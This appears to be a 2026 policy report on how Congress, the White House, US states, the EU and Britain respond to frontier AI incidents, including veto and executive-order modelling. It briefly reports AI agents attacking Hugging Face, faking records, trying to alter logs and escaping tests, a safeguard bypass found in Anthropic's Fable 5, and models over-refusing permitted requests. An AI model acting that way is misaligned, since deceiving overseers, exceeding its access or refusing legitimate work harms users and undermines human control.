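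The strength of the argument about China also depends on the rule being proposed. Limits on how fast capabilities grow could shrink American companies' lead, but having to report an accident within 72 hours would hardly slow them down. Knapp wrote in August that the administration was preparing a September summit with Xi on AI risk and safety, which suggests that it thought China had at least some interest in the subject. Trump's example of lost innovation, a plant that Google wanted to build in Finland, was about the difficulty of getting permits in the United States, a problem that none of the frontier AI bills would have caused.

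### What the November elections change

From January 2027, Democratic leaders will decide which bills reach a vote, which is probably the biggest change. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) describes AI as one of their main targets. Democrats will have other leverage, including investigations, spending negotiations and the power to block nominees (Franzen, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, 2026).

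Democrats and their allies had 47 Senate seats in 2026 and could have as many as 56 in the new Congress. If all 56 vote together, they would need four Republicans to end a filibuster, down from 13. Hawley, Kennedy and Jim Banks have already backed AI bills of some kind, so finding a fourth seems plausible. But Democrats may not all vote together, because the new senators from states such as Kansas and Texas could be more cautious than their colleagues.

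The veto is a bigger problem than the filibuster. Before the election, Democrats needed 20 Republican senators to override a veto, and they would need 11 even with 56 seats. In the pivot example, abolishing the filibuster would not raise the limit, because the override pivot would still accept nothing above 3.

Hashim expects a bill stronger than the July FRONTIER Act to pass in the first few months of 2027. He argues that defeat will make Republicans more willing to oppose Trump, that AI companies will tone down their opposition, and that Trump himself may blame his advisers and sign something he would once have rejected. These guesses are reasonable, and evidence that the veto matters less under an unpopular president gives them some support. But for a strong law to pass that soon, most of them must come true at once, and Trump had called the danger a hoax only seven weeks before the election.

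Congress could discourage a veto by attaching AI rules to a must-pass bill. The president would then have to accept or reject the whole package, a choice the model can't represent on its single scale. In December 2020 Trump vetoed the defence authorisation bill, partly because it did not repeal a law that protects internet companies from lawsuits. Congress overrode him by 322 votes to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. But he was about to leave office then, whereas in January 2027 he will have two years left.

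Democrats also have a reason not to compromise. Tim Groseclose and Nolan McCarty showed in *The Politics of Blame* (2001) that Congress may send the president a bill it expects him to veto, to make him look extreme to voters. Hickenlooper's letter calls the next two years an "audition" before the presidential election, and a vetoed AI bill could be useful in a campaign. But Trahan, a Democrat, has argued that her party can't wait until 2028 to give voters the AI rules they are asking for, and Moran has urged his fellow Republicans to offer safeguards of their own.

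## Why the president acts first and Congress often lets it stand

President Trump responded to Claude Mythos Preview with an executive order on 2 June 2026. That was 56 days after Anthropic announced the model and two days before a House subcommittee held its first hearing on frontier AI. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a directive that led the company to switch off two newer models worldwide within hours. Congress can't act that quickly because both chambers have to agree on a text, and until they do, the president's decision normally stands.

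### Speed, information and existing powers

The executive branch often learns about a danger before Congress does. Duncan (2026) reports in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* that Amazon alerted the government after its researchers found a possible way around the safeguards of Anthropic's model Fable 5. Members of Congress can ask agencies for a briefing, but the agencies largely decide what to tell them.

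Presidents can then draw on powers that earlier Congresses delegated, mostly with other threats in mind. Three are especially useful for AI:

- Under an export control law of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a licence for sending sensitive technology abroad. Sharing it with a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export. The law exempts these decisions from most of the usual procedures for challenging an agency in court.
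- The Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War law, lets the president put government orders ahead of private ones and demand information from companies.
- The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat block transactions in which foreigners have an interest.

Joe Biden's AI order of October 2023 used two of these laws. It used the Defense Production Act to require developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. It also called for rules on foreign customers who rent American computing power to train AI. Biden based those rules on a national emergency over hacking that dated from April 2015, according to the White House's message to Congress, *House Document 118-75* (2023). Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, which ended the reporting requirement.

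### What the courts allow

In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the government to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that he had no authority to do so. In a separate opinion that became more influential than the Court's own, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has said nothing, and weakest when Congress has opposed it. A president who can point to a statute, even an old one, is therefore much safer in court.

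Congress used to keep some control over the powers it delegated through the legislative veto, a clause that let one or both chambers cancel an executive decision without the president's signature. The Supreme Court struck this down in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), after the House cancelled a decision to let a former student, Jagdish Chadha, stay in the country. It held that a measure with the force of law has to pass both chambers and go to the president. Justice Byron White, who dissented, counted nearly 200 statutes with such clauses. Since that ruling, when Congress tries to overrule a president, the president can usually veto the attempt.

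Newer rulings limit what agencies can do with unclear laws. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means rather than defer to an agency's reasonable reading. Under the "major questions doctrine", an agency also needs clear permission from Congress for decisions of vast economic and political importance. Brookings' *As technology races forward* (2024) argues that these rulings hand decisions about AI to the companies, since agencies can no longer stretch a general mandate to cover a new technology. That concern is fair for domestic safety rules, but judges still respect discretion that a statute plainly grants, so Congress can give an agency power over frontier AI if it says so clearly.

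Trump used emergency powers under IEEPA to impose tariffs on goods from nearly every country. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, again by six votes to three, that the act doesn't authorise tariffs. The majority reasoned that a power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to tax them. Chief Justice Roberts also applied the major questions doctrine, quoting Jackson's remark that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". He pointed out that on the government's reading, a president could gain the power just by declaring an emergency, and Congress would then need a veto-proof majority to restrain it. Only two other justices joined that part of the opinion, so it isn't settled whether the doctrine covers emergency laws.

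The tariff ruling probably does little to protect an AI company from export controls. IEEPA expressly allows a president to prohibit exports, and the Commerce Department used separate export control powers against Anthropic. A president who loses in court under one statute can also try another. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) notes that Trump reimposed some of the tariffs under other laws, and that opponents are challenging those tariffs in court too.

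Judges may be too slow to intervene. The Supreme Court took 55 days to rule on Truman's seizure of the steel mills and more than a year to rule on the first of the emergency tariffs, whereas the restrictions on Anthropic lasted 18 days. Lower courts can move faster, and in March 2026 a federal judge granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction in its dispute with the Defense Department, which had designated the company a supply chain risk. In June, Anthropic and the Commerce Department settled matters in private talks.

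*Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, strengthened the president by ending a 90-year-old arrangement under which Congress could protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president (Caputo, 2026, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*). The Court has also declined to revive an old doctrine that would limit how much power Congress can delegate, so Congress can still delegate a great deal, but it can't easily keep that power from the president. A new AI regulator would in practice answer to the president, even if Congress called it independent.

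### How an executive order changes the pivot example

Political scientist William Howell's *Power without Persuasion* (2003) presents a theory of how presidents act alone. A president has to persuade Congress to pass a new law but can change policy immediately by issuing an order, and opponents then need enough votes to change it again.

In the pivot example, the president can lower the limit on how strict a law can be by setting policy first. After the shock, the president still wants a strictness of 1, and the override pivot, the 67th senator, wants 2.5. With no federal rule in place, that senator accepts any law up to 5. If the president first sets policy at some level *p*, the senator compares every bill with *p* instead of with 0, and accepts it only if it is no farther above 2.5 than *p* is below 2.5. The strictest possible law is then 2.5 + (2.5 − *p*), or 5 − *p*.

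| Policy the president sets first | Strictest law that can pass | Final policy | Distance from the president's ideal of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (0) | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 2.5 | No stricter law | 2.5 | 1.5 |

The third column assumes that the median senator, who wants 7, gets the strictest law that can pass. The president wants 1 but does best by choosing 2.5, which is much stricter, because Congress would replace an order at 1 with a law at 4. Howell argued that real presidents sometimes issue a moderate order to prevent a stronger law.

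This result assumes that the president has the legal authority to set policy at 2.5 and that companies obey the order as they would a law. It also assumes that senators care only about the policy, not about who made it or whether the next president can revoke it. A senator who wanted a lasting rule might vote for a law at 2.5 even if an order already set policy there, and might accept a slightly stricter law.

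A voluntary programme clearly violates the assumption about obedience. If voluntary testing counts as 0.5 on this scale, the limit falls only from 5 to 4.5, so the programme would barely hinder a strong law.

Howell's data broadly support the theory. Presidents issued fewer major orders when the majority party in Congress was strong enough to pass laws. Congress rarely managed to overturn an order, and presidents won more than 80% of the court cases over executive orders between 1942 and 1998. However, presidents presumably avoid orders they expect Congress or the courts to reject, so this record makes them look more powerful than they are.

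### Do legislators defer in a crisis?

In the pivot example, senators know what they want and lack only the votes, but in a real crisis they may be unsure and may trust the president's judgement more than their own. Howell, Saul Jackman and Jon Rogowski argue in *The Wartime President* (2013) that this happens in war. Members of Congress normally weigh a policy's effects on the country against its effects on their own districts. In wartime they give the national effects more weight, and because the president knows more about those, they move towards the president's position.

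The three researchers tested this using budgets and votes. Congress's spending decisions were closer to the president's requests in wartime than in peacetime. Members also voted more in line with the president's views early in the Second World War and after the September 2001 attacks. The evidence from Korea, Vietnam and the Gulf War was weaker. The sample contains few wars, and a president at war may request a budget that Congress was going to approve anyway, which would bring spending closer to the request even if Congress wasn't deferring.

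The legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue more broadly in *Terror in the Balance* (2007) and *The Executive Unbound* (2010) that legislatures and courts defer in emergencies because they lack the information and speed to do anything else, and that they are usually right to defer. They think elections and public opinion restrain presidents more than statutes do. Their evidence includes the PATRIOT Act and the 2008 bank rescue, in which Congress gave the executive most of what it asked for.

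Congress put expiry dates in the PATRIOT Act, and the House voted down the bank rescue before accepting a revised version, so Congress was far from fully deferential even in Posner and Vermeule's favourite cases. Stephen Holmes, in *In Case of Emergency* (2009), argued against the idea that emergencies call for wide discretion, noting that hospital staff follow strict protocols in an emergency because people under pressure make predictable mistakes. The tariff case supports both sides. The Supreme Court stopped a president who had declared an emergency, but he then brought back some of the tariffs under other laws, which is roughly what Posner and Vermeule would expect.

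This research is hard to apply to AI in 2026. Presidents at war ask Congress for money and new powers, whereas Trump mostly wanted Congress to leave AI alone. Congress's inaction could therefore mean that members deferred to him or that their leaders wouldn't hold a vote. The letters members wrote over the summer are better evidence, and they weren't very deferential.

### From the June order to the December deadlines

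Trump planned to sign an AI order on 21 May but rejected the draft hours beforehand. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, says that Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks reportedly raised concerns. Trump signed a milder version in private on 2 June.

Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary testing scheme. Developers could let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. Under one clause, nothing in this part of the order authorises mandatory licensing of new models.

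The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out several gaps in the order. Major developers could decline to take part, and 30 days might be too short to find the risks. The order provided no new money, and the Treasury had not specifically requested any for the clearinghouse it was to set up to coordinate fixes for software flaws. Some of the tasks also resembled those in the Biden order that Trump had revoked. In effect, the government spent part of 2026 rebuilding what it had abandoned in 2025, which is a common problem with making policy by executive order.

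On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Duncan reported six days later that the government had still given no official explanation. Anthropic thought Amazon's finding had triggered the ban and disputed how serious the finding was. The department let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted all the restrictions on 30 June. OpenAI also limited access to its new model, GPT-5.6, on 26 June after talks with the administration.

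The directive didn't legally contradict the June order. The order's licensing clause covers only its own testing scheme, and the Commerce Department already had its export powers. But developers had just heard that they would not need the government's permission to release a model, and ten days later the government removed one.

Members of Congress complained quickly. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House, including Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. They called the directive "a significant new application of export control authorities" and asked what analysis officials had done beforehand. They also asked how the department distinguished Anthropic's models from those of other companies. Without an answer, those companies would have to guess whether they were next.

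Leicht and Phillips-Robins call another danger of improvised bans "governance by streetlight". The government acts on whatever it happens to hear about, so a developer that discovers a dangerous ability in its own model has a reason to keep quiet. In June, Amazon's report to the government apparently led to a worldwide shutdown, so other companies may hesitate to make similar reports about their own products.

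On 3 August five Democratic senators wrote to six senior officials, in a letter published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026). The senators argued that the executive has to keep Congress fully informed when it uses powers Congress has delegated. They asked nine sets of questions, including which laws the administration would use to restrict models and how a company could appeal, and gave the administration 30 days to answer. They conceded in the letter that officials may have had real security concerns. The press release from Senator Warner's office, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), was harsher.

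The senators wanted a statutory framework, mainly because customers who can't predict when an American model will disappear may turn to Chinese ones. As evidence, they noted that a Chinese lab's share price roughly doubled after the June directive. The rise is evidence of what investors expected, but it doesn't show that any customers switched. Their stronger example was that Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model to investigate the attack by OpenAI's models, because American models refused too many of its requests. But those refusals came from the companies' own safeguards, and the senators did not show that government pressure had caused them.

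By mid-September the heads of AI companies were calling for regulation, but PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that neither Trump nor Congress was rushing to act. On 29 September Trump and several technology executives signed voluntary commitments at the White House. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Each company would be responsible for developing its technology safely, with internal controls and outside review.

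The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published deadlines for the six signatories: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| What each company has agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
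| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and schedule for introducing technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum in-house standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have an independent committee of its board meet and check its compliance | 31 January 2027 |

These promises are more specific than the September text, but a company can meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor, even if the auditor has not started work. Stan notes that the promises set no date for finishing the audits. The pledges remain voluntary, and Amazon has not signed, although its founder Jeff Bezos attended the White House lunch on the day of the accord.

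### Did these measures replace legislation or prompt it?

The forceful export restrictions prompted bills in Congress. Obernolte and Lieu both signed the June letter about the restrictions, and five weeks later each introduced a bill that included an explicit power to suspend a dangerous model. OpenAI's disclosure that week also contributed, but members had begun asking for clearer rules a month earlier.

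On the day the voluntary accord was signed, House Speaker Mike Johnson praised the industry's "statement of principles" but did not commit to any legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). When a reporter asked Trump why people should trust the companies to regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people." Sen. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, doubted that companies preparing to go public would put safety ahead of their share price.

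That same day, Sen. Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. The bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department that could set binding standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release, and to report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in imminent danger. Ted Cruz objected. He said the bill gave too much authority to the board and the department, and he wanted a role for "independent judges". He also said a federal law must deal with the patchwork of state laws.

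None of the reasons Cruz gave was that the accord had made a law unnecessary. He said he was still working on a bill about catastrophic risks with John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, and Amy Klobuchar. The accord also can't have kept the House from voting in September, because members had gone home nearly two weeks before it was signed. According to the accord, "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time. The Republican senator Thom Tillis thought legislators might learn from self-imposed rules what to write into law.

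No law was about to pass, so the accord didn't replace one, but it did make waiting easier to defend. Leicht and Phillips-Robins, who wrote before the accord, think the executive has good reason to go first because neither the government nor outside testers can yet evaluate models on a large scale, and Congress shouldn't be expected to fix that quickly. Phillips-Robins advised Biden's commerce secretary, so the confidence in agencies is unsurprising, but the point about capacity is sound because a law that requires tests won't help much if nobody can carry them out.

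The January deadlines will be a better test of whether the accord displaces legislation. If the six companies meet them and the audits look serious, some senators whose votes could decide a veto override may conclude that the accord is enough. If a company hires a lenient auditor or misses a deadline, supporters of a law can cite a specific failure.

### How Congress can take power back

The methods available to Congress differ mainly in what happens if it fails to act.

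| Method | If Congress does nothing | Can a veto save the president's power? |
|---|---|---|
| Disapproval resolution | The president keeps the power | Yes |
| Limit in a spending bill | The president keeps the power | Yes, but the rest of the bill fails too |
| Expiry date already in the law | The power ends | No |
| Approval requirement already in the law | The president can't use the power | No |

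Disapproval resolutions have the worst record. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 originally let the two chambers end an emergency without the president, but after *Chadha*, Congress changed the law so that the resolution goes to the president. In 2019 Congress voted twice to end the emergency Trump had declared to pay for a border wall. He vetoed both resolutions, and Congress overrode neither veto. In 2023 Congress did end the Covid-19 emergency, but Biden signed that resolution and had already planned to end the emergency a month later. Dozens of emergencies under IEEPA are still in force, the oldest dating from the Iranian hostage crisis.

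The Congressional Review Act of 1996 gives Congress a fast way to cancel an agency's new rules. Congress used it successfully once before 2017 and 16 times in the first two years of Trump's first term, mostly against rules left over from the Obama administration. It works well when a new president wants to undo a predecessor's rules, but badly when the current president supports the rule. The act probably wouldn't have covered the directive to Anthropic, which applied to a single company, and a voluntary accord contains no rule for Congress to cancel.

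Spending limits have worked better. In 1973 Congress forced an end to American bombing in Cambodia by cutting off the money, after President Nixon vetoed an earlier attempt. In 2003 it stopped funding Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon project to search huge collections of personal data for signs of terrorism, although some of the research reportedly continued in secret. From 2011 it barred spending federal money to bring prisoners from Guantánamo Bay to the United States, and President Obama never managed to close the prison. In each case the president needed money for something Congress could identify.

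In AI policy, Congress has less funding to withhold. It could refuse to fund the clearinghouse in the June order, but that would weaken the country's defences against hacking, which few members want. It would do better to target the Commerce Department, by forbidding it to spend money on restricting an American model unless it explains its reasons to the relevant committees within a few days. The accord costs the government so little that Congress has almost no control over it through the budget.

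When a law giving the president a power has an expiry date, gridlock ends the power instead of preserving it. Section 215 of the PATRIOT Act, the basis for the secret collection of phone records, lapsed in March 2020 because the two chambers and the president couldn't agree on a renewal. But that was unusual, and members often renew expiring powers without reconsidering them. Congress has renewed the Defense Production Act more than 50 times since 1950, often with little debate.

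Approval requirements are stronger, because the president has to win a vote before acting. After *Chadha*, Congress applied one to the president's power to reorganise the government, then let the power expire at the end of 1984. In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, O'Keefe (2026) proposes a similar requirement for the government's own use of AI. Congress would forbid advanced AI in easily abused functions, such as criminal investigations and domestic intelligence, unless it had approved the system. The president would have to submit a detailed plan for each system, including its safeguards and test results, and Congress would approve it by passing an ordinary law, possibly with an expiry date.

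O'Keefe argues that soldiers and civil servants can refuse an illegal order, while an AI system could be built to obey every order. Because one system could eventually do the work of a whole department, O'Keefe thinks its design deserves as much scrutiny as the appointment of a department's head. O'Keefe acknowledges the objection that Congress is badly gridlocked and short of technical expertise, so the proposal includes a new research office under Congress's control. Delay would also be less harmful here than in an emergency, since people could keep doing the work until Congress approved a system.

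It's hard to say how often Congress succeeds, because a president may quietly drop a plan when members threaten to cut its funding, without any recorded vote. The visible successes mostly involve money or a power about to expire.

Congress has to pass a law to impose an expiry date or an approval requirement, and the president can veto that law. Its best chance comes when a president needs a new power, as in 2008, when the Treasury had to accept oversight bodies in return for the bank rescue. The Trump administration did not need Congress to give it power over Anthropic's models, because the Commerce Department already had export controls. If a court ruled that those controls can't be used to take a model away from American users, the president would have to ask Congress for a new law, and Congress could set conditions.

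## How state, European and British legislatures responded

The European Union and three American states have passed laws regulating frontier AI. Neither Congress nor the British Parliament has, although the British government can usually get any bill it wants passed.

### ChatGPT and the European Union's AI Act

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, where the 27 member governments vote, then have to agree on a text. The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The draft sorted AI systems by use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, put strict requirements on "high-risk" uses such as hiring, and left most others alone.

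ChatGPT didn't fit this scheme, because the same model could rank job applicants or write a poem. Lawyers and legislators used the terms "foundation model" and "general-purpose model" for models like this, which others can adapt to many tasks. *A law for foundation models* (2023) argued that a fixed list of regulated uses was "too static" for such models.

On 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, the member governments approved a position in the Council that covered general-purpose AI but left most of the details for later. They had negotiated the text for months, so ChatGPT can't have prompted it. The Parliament had not yet settled its own position and could still react to ChatGPT.

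Two European Parliament committees agreed on a text of the AI Act in May 2023. Its duties for providers of foundation models were perhaps the biggest change from earlier drafts, according to Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* (2023). The full Parliament adopted its position on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions (Mondaq's *European Parliament Adopts Negotiating Mandate on European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023)). That was 196 days after ChatGPT's release and one day after the US Senate's AI briefing for all members.

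The Parliament's new Article 28b would have required every provider of a foundation model to reduce foreseeable risks, examine its training data for bias and document its tests before putting the model on the market. Providers of chatbots and image generators would also have had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023) pointed out that foundation models would not have counted as high-risk by default. Fieldfisher's *The proposed regulation of AI foundation models and generative purpose AI* (2023) nevertheless judged that such rules would probably have forced models like GPT-3 off the market immediately.

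In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing these duties with codes of conduct. France and Germany each had a promising young developer, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, and both companies had lobbied against strict rules. Blocking a law in the Council takes at least four governments representing more than 35% of the EU's population. The three countries had about 47% and needed only one more government, so the Parliament had to take them seriously.

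Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, after three days of talks. It kept binding rules but divided them into two levels:

- All providers of general-purpose models must document them, give information to companies that build on them, respect copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Open-source models are exempt from some of this.
- Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ computing operations in training, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws.

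The Parliament therefore secured its main demand, binding rules specifically for foundation models. It had also wanted every provider to reduce risks before release, but the act requires this only for the largest models. The Parliament approved the final text in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, and the act came into force on 1 August 2024, 610 days after ChatGPT's release.

The European Commission's head start on ChatGPT mattered because the EU's AI Act took three years and three months to go from proposal to entry into force. At the same pace, a bill proposed on the day of ChatGPT's release would have come into force in March 2026.

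Even then the rules took effect slowly. The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, 1,341 days after ChatGPT's release. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month, over agents that had escaped their tests. Some lawyers think the act's research exemption covers such tests, according to The Next Web. If they are right, the act applies to models once they are on the market but not to the kind of incident that alarmed legislators in July.

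The Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the rules for high-risk uses, and the Parliament and Council agreed the following May. Employers, banks and others now have until December 2027 to comply, instead of August 2026. The rules legislators added to the act after ChatGPT's release will therefore have applied for more than two years before much of the original 2021 proposal takes effect.

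### California's two attempts

State Sen. Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

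The state Senate first passed the bill by 32 votes to 1, and both chambers comfortably approved the final version in August. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did several Californian Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Anthropic, which had obtained some amendments, thought the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, so it might miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous, and that it ignored how people would use the models. Democrats had enough seats in both chambers to override him but didn't try. California's legislature has not overridden a governor in more than 40 years.

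Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. Their final report, in June 2025, emphasised transparency, and Wiener expanded a smaller bill, SB 53, to reflect that. The Senate gave the bill, which Anthropic endorsed, final approval by 29 votes to 8, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and follow them, and to publish a report with each new model. They must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report serious risks. It does not require outside audits, include a shutdown requirement or ban the release of a dangerous model.

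California's two attempts come closest here to a controlled comparison. The governor, sponsor, majority party and local industry were the same both times, and only the milder bill became law. The comparison isn't perfect, because by 2025 Newsom also had an expert report to rely on, and Congress had just tried to stop states from regulating AI at all.

SB 53 was in force when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, but it may not have required OpenAI to report the attack. The law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt. Another clause covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, and it may cover this attack because the agents faked records and tried to alter logs. But that clause applies only if there is a materially increased risk of catastrophe, which OpenAI could dispute. The July version of the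 FRONTIER Act would have closed this gap by counting any loss of control as an incident.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California had finished SB 53. The bill was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53 and would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislative leaders agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The rewritten law keeps a 72-hour reporting deadline, which is shorter than SB 53's, and creates an office to oversee developers.

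Illinois went further than either state. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies the law's main addition as a yearly audit by an independent third party. The law also sets up internal channels for employees' warnings and stops local governments from writing their own AI rules (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the state's attorney general can seek them (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

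| Bill | Votes | Outcome | Outside audits? | In effect from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Senate 32–1 (first vote) | Vetoed 29 September 2024 | Yes | Never |
| SB 53, California | Senate 29–8 (final vote) | Signed 29 September 2025 | No | January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, New York | Senate 58–1, Assembly 119–22 | Signed December 2025, amended 2026 | No | January 2027 |
| SB 315, Illinois | Senate 52–5, House 110–0 | Signed 6 July 2026 | Yes | January 2027, audits from January 2028 |

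No single event clearly produced any of these bills. ChatGPT drew attention to AI, but Wiener introduced SB 1047 more than 14 months after its release. SB 53 grew out of a veto and an expert report. The Illinois votes (listed in Tech Jacks Solutions, 2026) are the most likely to have been affected by the 2026 shocks, because the House voted 50 days after the Mythos announcement. The announcement may have made a unanimous vote easier, but legislators took most of the text from the other two states. CBS News' *Pritzker signs new Illinois law creating accountability for artificial intelligence developers* reports that legislators wanted to advance a national standard that they thought Washington had failed to provide. In Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, the bill's sponsor, Sen. Mary Edly-Allen, presents it as a way to act "before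 a preventable catastrophe occurs". Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill 15 days before OpenAI's disclosure, so the July incidents can't have contributed.

Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), like Knapp, describes the three laws as essentially a national framework. That seems right for now, because a company that publishes a good safety plan for California has done much of the work of complying with the other two laws. It would become less accurate if states added more requirements like the Illinois audit.

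### Why Britain has no general AI law

A British government normally has a majority in the House of Commons, and its MPs usually vote as their leaders ask. The House of Lords can delay most bills by about a year but can't stop them. Labour won 411 of the 650 Commons seats in July 2024 after promising binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful AI models. More than two years later, it had not introduced a bill to create those rules.

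The British government controls most of the debating time in Parliament, so bills from ordinary members rarely become law without its help. On 8 September 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, introduced a bill to ban the development of superintelligence. More than 70 members of the two houses, including 15 former ministers, urged the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The government replied that the bill was not the right approach.

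Six days later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which Sobel chairs, published broader demands in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). It called for a dedicated AI law, a new regulator, a ban on the most dangerous uses and a requirement for prior approval of some others. The committee pointed out in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) that British regulators can't test AI systems before release or block them. Developers work with the government's AI Security Institute voluntarily, and the institute has no legal powers.

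The year's shocks didn't prompt this report, since the committee began its inquiry in July 2025 and finished taking evidence before many of them. Most of its examples are about what existing systems do to people, such as generating fake sexual images and profiling prisoners. A bill based on the report would look more like the European Union's original 2021 draft than like SB 53. The government's reply of 20 November emphasised the role of existing specialist regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

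Ministers have given several reasons for not legislating. In July 2026, shortly before Burnham took office, a minister told the House of Lords that the government was preparing a bill to make regulation support growth. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in the autumn that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain lacked the power supply and data centres to build superintelligence, and that copyright law already made it illegal to train a frontier language model in Britain. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes a lawyer who thought Narayan was overstating the law. A developer that copies material without permission risks a lawsuit from the copyright owners, but the law does not ban training itself. Narayan's argument also does not cover models that companies train abroad and sell in Britain, which a British law could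 regulate as the EU's does.

Burnham's own reason is that international principles should come first. On 30 November he told a committee of senior members of Parliament that he wanted the G20, a group of large economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. It would cover human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks, and the use of AI for good (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He quoted a letter from the AI Security Institute, which warned that AI systems could "advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". According to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), Burnham also said that some people at the AI companies had told him intervention was needed.

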